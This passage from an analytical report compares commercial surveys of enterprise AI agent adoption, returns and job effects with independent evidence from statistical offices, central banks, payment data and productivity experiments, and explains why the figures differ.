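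With a year to go, the evidence is mixed. In KPMG's global survey in the spring of 2026, nearly half of business leaders said they had scaled back agents because the costs outweighed the benefits. In a McKinsey survey at about the same time, only about one in ten respondents said costs had constrained their organisation's use of agents. That is roughly 16% of those whose organisations used agents, who made up about 64% of respondents. KPMG surveyed larger companies, which may have more agents to cut back, but that is unlikely to explain all of this surprisingly large gap. Neither question measures cancellation.

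### Why results fall short of plans

Optimism explains at least part of the gap. In *The rise of enterprise AI agents*, Tray.ai reports that 58% of respondents expected to deploy an agent in under three weeks, while 30% were managing it. In Gartner's (2025) survey of marketing technology leaders, 45% of those with agents said vendors' products fell short, yet 89% still expected significant benefits for their business, so at least a third must have given both answers. Half of the leaders also said their organisation lacked the technology and data it needed to deploy agents. Some may have good reasons for confidence, such as a better agent they are building themselves, but together these answers suggest that executives don't always adjust their expectations to what they have seen.

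Cost and security are the practical obstacles that come up most often. In PwC's survey they tied as the top challenges, at 34% each. Security also came first in Tray.ai's survey, where 53% of leaders and 62% of practitioners named it. Among leaders, the complexity of integration came second, at 40%. For AI projects in general, companies told S&P Global that the main obstacles were cost, data privacy and security. In S&P Global (2024), the firm's chief analyst, Eric Hanselman, had named data quality and limited budgets as the leading causes of failure.

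Publishers tend to emphasise the obstacles they can help with. Tray.ai led its press release with the need for technology upgrades, although respondents were more worried about security. PwC called cost and security "safe excuses" and argued that the real challenges were connecting agents across workflows (19%), organisational change (17%) and employee adoption (14%), which respondents had ranked at the bottom. Its survey results are evidence against this, and PwC sells advice on organisational change. PwC could still be right, since executives may find it easier to blame a budget than their own management. In McKinsey's 2026 results, however, one in five respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, which gives some support to the executives' view on cost.

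Some executives may also report plans because they feel they ought to have them. An executive who fears falling behind, and whose board is asking about AI, may find it awkward to say that the company has no plans for agents. A plan is easy to report, and no one will check it. This explanation is plausible, but none of the surveys tests it. It also fits McKinsey's results on jobs less well than optimism does, because few executives would feel obliged to tell a pollster that they expect to cut staff.

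Executives can also underestimate how much their employees use AI. McKinsey's *Leaders underestimate employees’ AI use* reports that C-suite leaders thought 4% of employees used generative AI for at least 30% of their daily work, while 13% of employees said they did. Many executives may not know how quickly their company is changing, which would make even their sincere plans unreliable.

### Late or abandoned

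Many plans that miss a deadline are carried out later. If a company plans to launch an agent in December and launches it in March, its plan was still a good guide to what it would do. The growth in scaling at large organisations in McKinsey's surveys is consistent with many such delays. The jump in KPMG's deployment figure in early 2026 is also consistent with them, but is less reliable evidence.

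Delay is a less convincing explanation for unmet plans to start using agents, because the share of organisations without agents barely changed over a year in McKinsey's survey. It seems that companies already working with agents often expand their use later than they hoped, and that many others keep postponing the start.

The next McKinsey survey could help distinguish delayed job cuts from mistaken forecasts. At least 18% of respondents in 2025 expected a decrease that had not happened a year later. If those decreases were only a year late, at least 18% of respondents should report one in 2027, not counting any new cuts. A result close to 14% again would mean that most of the expected decreases were mistaken forecasts or that companies had postponed them a second time.

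## Checking survey figures against independent data

Statistical offices, central banks and university researchers also measure companies' use of AI, and they do not sell agents. Very little of their evidence is about agents specifically, but it still provides a check on the commercial figures. The share of companies using agents cannot be higher than the share using AI. If AI is raising productivity at most companies, some of the effect should also show up in their output or staffing.

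### Official business surveys

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers about 1.2 million businesses in six rotating groups, so each business gets the questions once every 12 weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Census data, puts the share of US employers using AI at 17.3% in mid-November 2025, 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, and 25.0% by 1 November 2026.

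Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates a yearly survey of enterprises with at least 10 employees. According to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025), 20% of these enterprises used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. National offices have begun to publish results for 2026, which show large increases. Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) gives 37% for Germany, up from 26%. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports 55% for Finland, up 17 points in one year. Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026) reports 18.5% for Latvia, up 6.3 points.

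These increases support the commercial finding that companies took up AI quickly between 2025 and 2026. But the level of regular AI use reported by McKinsey's 2026 respondents, nearly nine in ten organisations, was more than three times the Census share.

The Census survey's size can hide its low response rate. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyse a special set of AI questions that the bureau added from November 2025 to February 2026. About 117,000 businesses responded, but they were only around 10% of those asked, a rate no better than that of many online panels. The survey still has two advantages over a panel. The bureau draws its sample from a list of the country's businesses, so it can check which sizes and industries failed to reply. The survey is also mostly about revenue, staffing, hours and prices, so enthusiasm for AI gives executives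 little reason to respond. Some European countries make the survey compulsory, including Ireland, where the CSO's *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2026* (2026) is statutory.

### How small companies lower the rate

Most businesses in a random sample are small. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the results of six Census surveys up to 4 October 2026 for each size of business. The table shows those averages alongside the shares of US firms and employment from Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note.

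| Employees | Use AI | Share of US firms | Share of US employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 21–24% | 95% | 26.6% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% | 1.5% | 9.7% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% | 0.9% | 56.2% |

If we take 23% for the smallest group and count every firm once, the overall rate is:

(0.95 × 23%) + (0.026 × 27.9%) + (0.015 × 33.5%) + (0.009 × 40.7%) ≈ 23%

Weighting each group by the number of people it employs gives a much higher figure from the same answers:

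(0.266 × 23%) + (0.076 × 27.9%) + (0.097 × 33.5%) + (0.562 × 40.7%) ≈ 34%

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* estimates that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26 and that 32% of employees worked at those firms. The true share of employees is probably higher, because the very largest employers seem to use more AI than others in the top size group.

Both calculations are valid, but commercial surveys usually produce neither. A software vendor counting potential customers needs the first, and an economist asking how many workers AI could affect needs the second.

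### The effect of the question

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions". A shop that used a chatbot to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the first question and yes to the second. The measured rate jumped from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026).

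The change made the survey more useful, but its new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. In *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, Ramp welcomes the new wording because so much AI use is in the back office, but mentions a Census economist who opposed it because of the lost comparability.

Eurostat words its question differently, asking European enterprises whether they use any of eight listed technologies, such as speech recognition and machine learning. The list gives respondents eight chances to say yes and reminds them of uses they might have forgotten. Google Cloud's count of companies with a return in "at least one" area is similar, but the approach is less of a problem in Eurostat's survey because a company that uses one AI technology is an AI user.

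The St. Louis Fed economists estimated how American businesses would have answered the European question. In Europe, about five times as many firms used AI for any purpose as used it in production. About 7% of US firms used AI in production in early 2025, so the same ratio would put US use for any purpose at about 34%. The broader Census question later found only 17%, even though use had grown. The European ratio may not apply to the United States. The economists also suspect that one general question with a few examples still misses many uses, and the Census Bureau found higher rates when it asked about longer lists of technologies or functions.

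The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government use. The Census Bureau then changed its wording again. Since 19 October 2026 it has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the old name was AI and a new set of examples. The rate was 24.6% in the last survey before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the two after it. It had been rising by about 0.3 points per survey, so there is no sign yet of a large effect, but two surveys are too few to rule out a small one.

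Neither official survey counts agents. The Census Bureau's examples of AI included "virtual agents" from the start, when most people would have taken the term to mean customer-service chatbots, and the new list mentions virtual agents for customer service. A business answers yes whether it has ten agents or one chatbot. The nearest item on Eurostat's list is AI software that automates workflows or helps with decisions, which would also cover many systems that are not agents. ITU's *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage* (2025), a set of slides on the European questions, notes that so many products now include AI, or are said to, that it is unclear what counts. This difficulty would affect a question about agents even more.

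### Large companies only

Comparing only large companies narrows the gap between official statistics and commercial surveys, but the official figures are hard to reconcile with each other. According to the Census Bureau, about 41% of US businesses with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 63% of large enterprises in Latvia and 83% of Finnish enterprises with at least 100 employees. American workers report more AI use than European workers, so the Census figure is probably too low.

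Allen suggests several reasons. Businesses may still take the Census question to mean substantial use, and whoever fills in the form may not know about AI use in other departments. About 10–11% of respondents answered "don't know", but leaving them out raises the overall rate for the end of 2025 only from 18% to 20%, so these answers explain only a little. The two-week period is another likely reason, since a company that uses AI for its quarterly forecasts could truthfully answer no.

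Even if it is too low, the Census figure raises doubts about Google Cloud's sample. Google Cloud's 52%, converted to a share of all organisations, gave about 41% with agents in production in mid-2025. The same conversion of its 46% for North America gives about 36%. By Willison's reading of the Census data, only around 30% of US businesses with at least 250 employees used AI of any kind in February 2026. Any company with agents is using AI, so either the Census Bureau missed a lot of AI use or Google Cloud's respondents came from unusually advanced companies, and probably both.

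KPMG's figure of 62% for the third quarter of 2026 can't be checked against the Census survey, because the survey's largest size group starts at 250 employees, while the companies KPMG surveyed have at least $1 billion in revenue. If a tenth of the businesses in the Census group were that large and 62% of those had agents, they would account for only about 6 of the group's 41 percentage points, and the two results would be compatible.

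Companies' plans also look more reliable in official data than in McKinsey's figures on job cuts or Tray.ai's on deployment. Early in 2025, around 9% of US firms expected to be using AI within six months, and Allen found that the rate in June was in line with that. In the spring of 2026, Bonney and colleagues put the expected rate for the autumn at about 22%, and the actual rate was more than 24%. Most of these firms are small, and signing up for a chatbot takes less work than installing an agent. Still, the results weaken the claim that companies generally exaggerate their plans for AI. Companies that do exaggerate may be more likely to answer vendors' surveys.

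### What executives tell central banks

*Firm Data on AI*, the survey of executives in four countries by Yotzov and colleagues, is the best independent check on what AI has done for whole companies. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary by the NBER, the American research organisation that published the paper. The economists asked executives how AI had affected their own firms over the past three years and what effects they expected over the next three.

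The economists found that 69% of firms used AI. That is close to the figures in commercial surveys and far above the Census figure, largely because the economists give big employers' answers more weight. More than two-thirds of the executives regularly used AI themselves, but they averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

About nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity. (The first version of the paper, from February 2026, said over 80%.) Some of these firms don't use AI. If all of the 31% without AI reported no effect on productivity, then at most about 10 of the other 69 firms in every 100 saw one:

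10 ÷ 69 ≈ 14%

This is far lower than the 66% of adopters who reported higher productivity to PwC, and lower than the 37% of McKinsey's respondents who reported some effect on operating profit. The gap with PwC is probably because the two questions concern different levels of the firm. The gap with McKinsey is harder to explain, since both questions concern the whole firm. McKinsey's respondents could count savings too small to change productivity noticeably, and they may also have been more enthusiastic about AI.

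The executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with productivity up by 1.4%, output up by 0.8% and employment down by 0.7%. These figures are consistent, because 0.8% more output from 0.7% fewer people means about 1.5% more output per person. The expected gains are much smaller than those claimed by about a third of Google Cloud's respondents, who said generative AI had already raised annual revenue by at least 6%.

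The paper cannot show whether agents produce a return on investment, because executives answered questions about AI in general, and did so before the stronger agents of 2026 came out. A repeat of the survey might find larger effects.

In the American part of the research, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked executives in November 2025 about AI in general and about large language models, the kind of AI that agents run on. Allen reports that, weighted by employment, 78% of firms used AI and 54% used language models. PwC's survey had found 79% adopting agents seven months earlier, and even McKinsey's 62%, which includes companies only experimenting with agents, looks high next to 54%. The Atlanta Fed's figure could be too low, since some executives may not have known that a product contained a language model or may have ignored small trials. But if it is roughly right, many of PwC's respondents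 either worked at unusually advanced companies or were counting other software as agents.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and found that the productivity gains they perceived were larger than the measured ones. The economists think that revenue may take time to catch up. This explanation supports Google Cloud's argument that perceived productivity is an early sign of financial gains, but the gap would look the same if executives were too optimistic. Only later results can distinguish between the two explanations.

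### Jobs

The independent sources agree well on jobs. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares the answers.

| Effect of AI on total employment | December 2023–February 2024 | November 2025–February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

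The 2% is probably a share of businesses that use AI. Bonney and colleagues report it beside a finding that 66% of firms use AI to assist with tasks, and that 66% must be a share of AI users because only 18% of all firms use AI.

McKinsey's 2026 respondents reported more change, with 14% saying that AI had reduced the workforce and 8% that it had increased it. They looked back over a year instead of six months, and more of them worked at large organisations. But Tabarrok notes that the Census answers were similar for firms of all sizes, so size may not explain much of the difference. The official data strongly support McKinsey's main conclusion that most organisations have seen little change so far, but they do not support executives' expectations of much larger cuts.

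The average may hide some job losses. Bonney and colleagues also found that employment was more likely to be falling at firms that used AI in more business functions or had invested in changing their operations for it. Firms with broader use also performed better. This fits McKinsey's finding that its high performers had redesigned how they work, but neither result shows that AI was the cause. A well-run company may be better at both adopting AI and controlling staff costs.

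### Agents in real use

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that had deployed agents and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom worked on agents already in deployment. The researchers asked how people built the agents, how much the agents did on their own, and how people judged the quality of the agents' work.

The agents were fairly simple. In 68% of cases, an agent took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Dealing with the wrong invoice for 120 chairs takes about six steps, so an agent can do useful work within that limit, but running a whole purchasing department would take far more. Most teams also gave existing models written instructions instead of training their own.

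To evaluate the agent's work, 74% relied mainly on people to read and judge it. Human review makes sense for a refund or a legal summary, which may have no single correct answer that a program could test for. It also costs money, as it did for the retailer in the worked example. If most deployed agents need human review, surveys that let executives overlook this cost will overstate returns.

The study supports G2's finding that few companies give agents total autonomy, and Gartner's that only 15% of IT leaders were even considering fully autonomous ones. It casts doubt on EY's description of agents that need hardly any supervision. It can't be used to check adoption rates, because the researchers were looking for people who build agents. The 86 are 28% of the practitioners surveyed, but this share is not an estimate for companies in general. The study is also a year old, and current models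 can work for much longer without help. Someone would have to repeat it to find out whether companies now let them do so.

Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026), which reports Census data from American workers, suggests that agents are still a small part of AI use at work. Most people were using AI for everyday tasks, and few seemed to be building agents. But their answers would not include agents that run in the background, so the article is better evidence about employees' habits than about companies' systems.

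### Payments and usage logs

Payment records don't depend on what executives remember or want to believe. Ramp, which provides businesses with payment cards and finance software, counts a customer as an AI adopter if it pays for an AI product or service during the month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives Ramp's figure for September 2026 as 55.9%, from a sample of more than 85,000 US businesses. The Census rate at the time was less than half that.

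Ramp's customers are not a random sample of companies. Businesses that choose modern finance software are probably readier than most to pay for AI, which pushes the figure up. Ramp also misses some AI use, which pushes the figure down. It can't see free chatbots, employees' personal subscriptions, or AI features included in the price of ordinary office software, and it may miss purchases that customers make through another bank. These errors don't necessarily cancel out. Ramp sells AI products too, so it has some interest in the result, though payments are harder to exaggerate than opinions.

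The index supports the commercial surveys' finding that paying for AI is now common among American businesses that keep up with technology. It doesn't measure returns, because payments show only what a company spends. It also doesn't measure how much a company uses AI, since a company with one $20 subscription counts as an adopter just as one with a contract for 10,000 employees does. It can be used to check figures for agents only if the product a company pays for is clearly an agent and nothing else.

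AI developers can see more than Ramp because they have logs of what people ask their models to do. But Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that studies of chat logs classify too many conversations as generic activities that many occupations share. A request to "shorten this text" could come from a lawyer or a nurse, and the log may not show which. Each developer's logs also cover only its own users and give heavy users more weight.

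Bick and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of American workers instead, and describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". People use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of these, fewer than half of workers use it. This helps to reconcile high adoption figures for companies with low figures for results, because a company counts as an adopter once one department uses AI, but its productivity depends on how much of its work AI changes.

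### Gains that people feel and gains that researchers measure

Most workers who use AI believe that it saves them time. Among those who had used it in the previous week, Route Fifty reports the following estimates:

- more than four hours saved: 15%
- three to four hours: 15%
- one to two hours: 31%
- no time saved: 10%
- extra time needed: 3%

At least 61% therefore thought they had saved an hour or more, which supports McKinsey's finding that 80% of AI users feel more productive. But both results are impressions, so researchers have to time people with and without AI to find out whether they really work faster.

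In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, compared programmers' estimates of the time AI saved them with measurements of the time they took. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

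The result is out of date for current tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports on a larger experiment that METR began in August 2025. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. The uncertainty range of each estimate included no effect. Both estimates probably understate the time saved, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and those may be the tasks where AI helps most.

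METR's first trial is still good evidence that skilled people can misjudge the effect of AI on their own work by about 40 percentage points, and even get the direction wrong, though it is no longer evidence that AI slows programmers down. The programmers had just done the tasks themselves, while an executive estimating the productivity of a whole company has much less to go on. This weakens every commercial figure for returns that depends on an impression. However, the trial doesn't show that executives always overestimate, and the programmers worked on unusually large and familiar projects.

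Faster work can also fail to produce a proportional increase in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan described their results in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

Simple arithmetic shows how both figures can be right. Suppose that writing code is a third of the work needed for a release, and that the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, which is an increase of 180%, and leaves everything else as it was, the time for a release falls to:

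2/3 + (1/3 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 0.79 of the original

The team can then publish about 27% more releases, close to the 30% that the researchers found. This is only an illustration, and programmers may also have used AI to write longer code for the same features or to put more into each release.

The study's activity records support the many survey respondents who report that AI has made their developers more productive, but they weaken the inference that business results improve as well. A software company whose programmers write nearly three times as much code could report a very large gain to Google Cloud, yet have only 30% more releases and hardly any more users. Releases and downloads are not profits, so the study doesn't show whether the 30% was worth what the AI cost. Other kinds of work may also have different bottlenecks. When an AI customer-service agent settles an enquiry by itself, no later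 stage can delay the result, so the benefit could show up more directly in the company's accounts.
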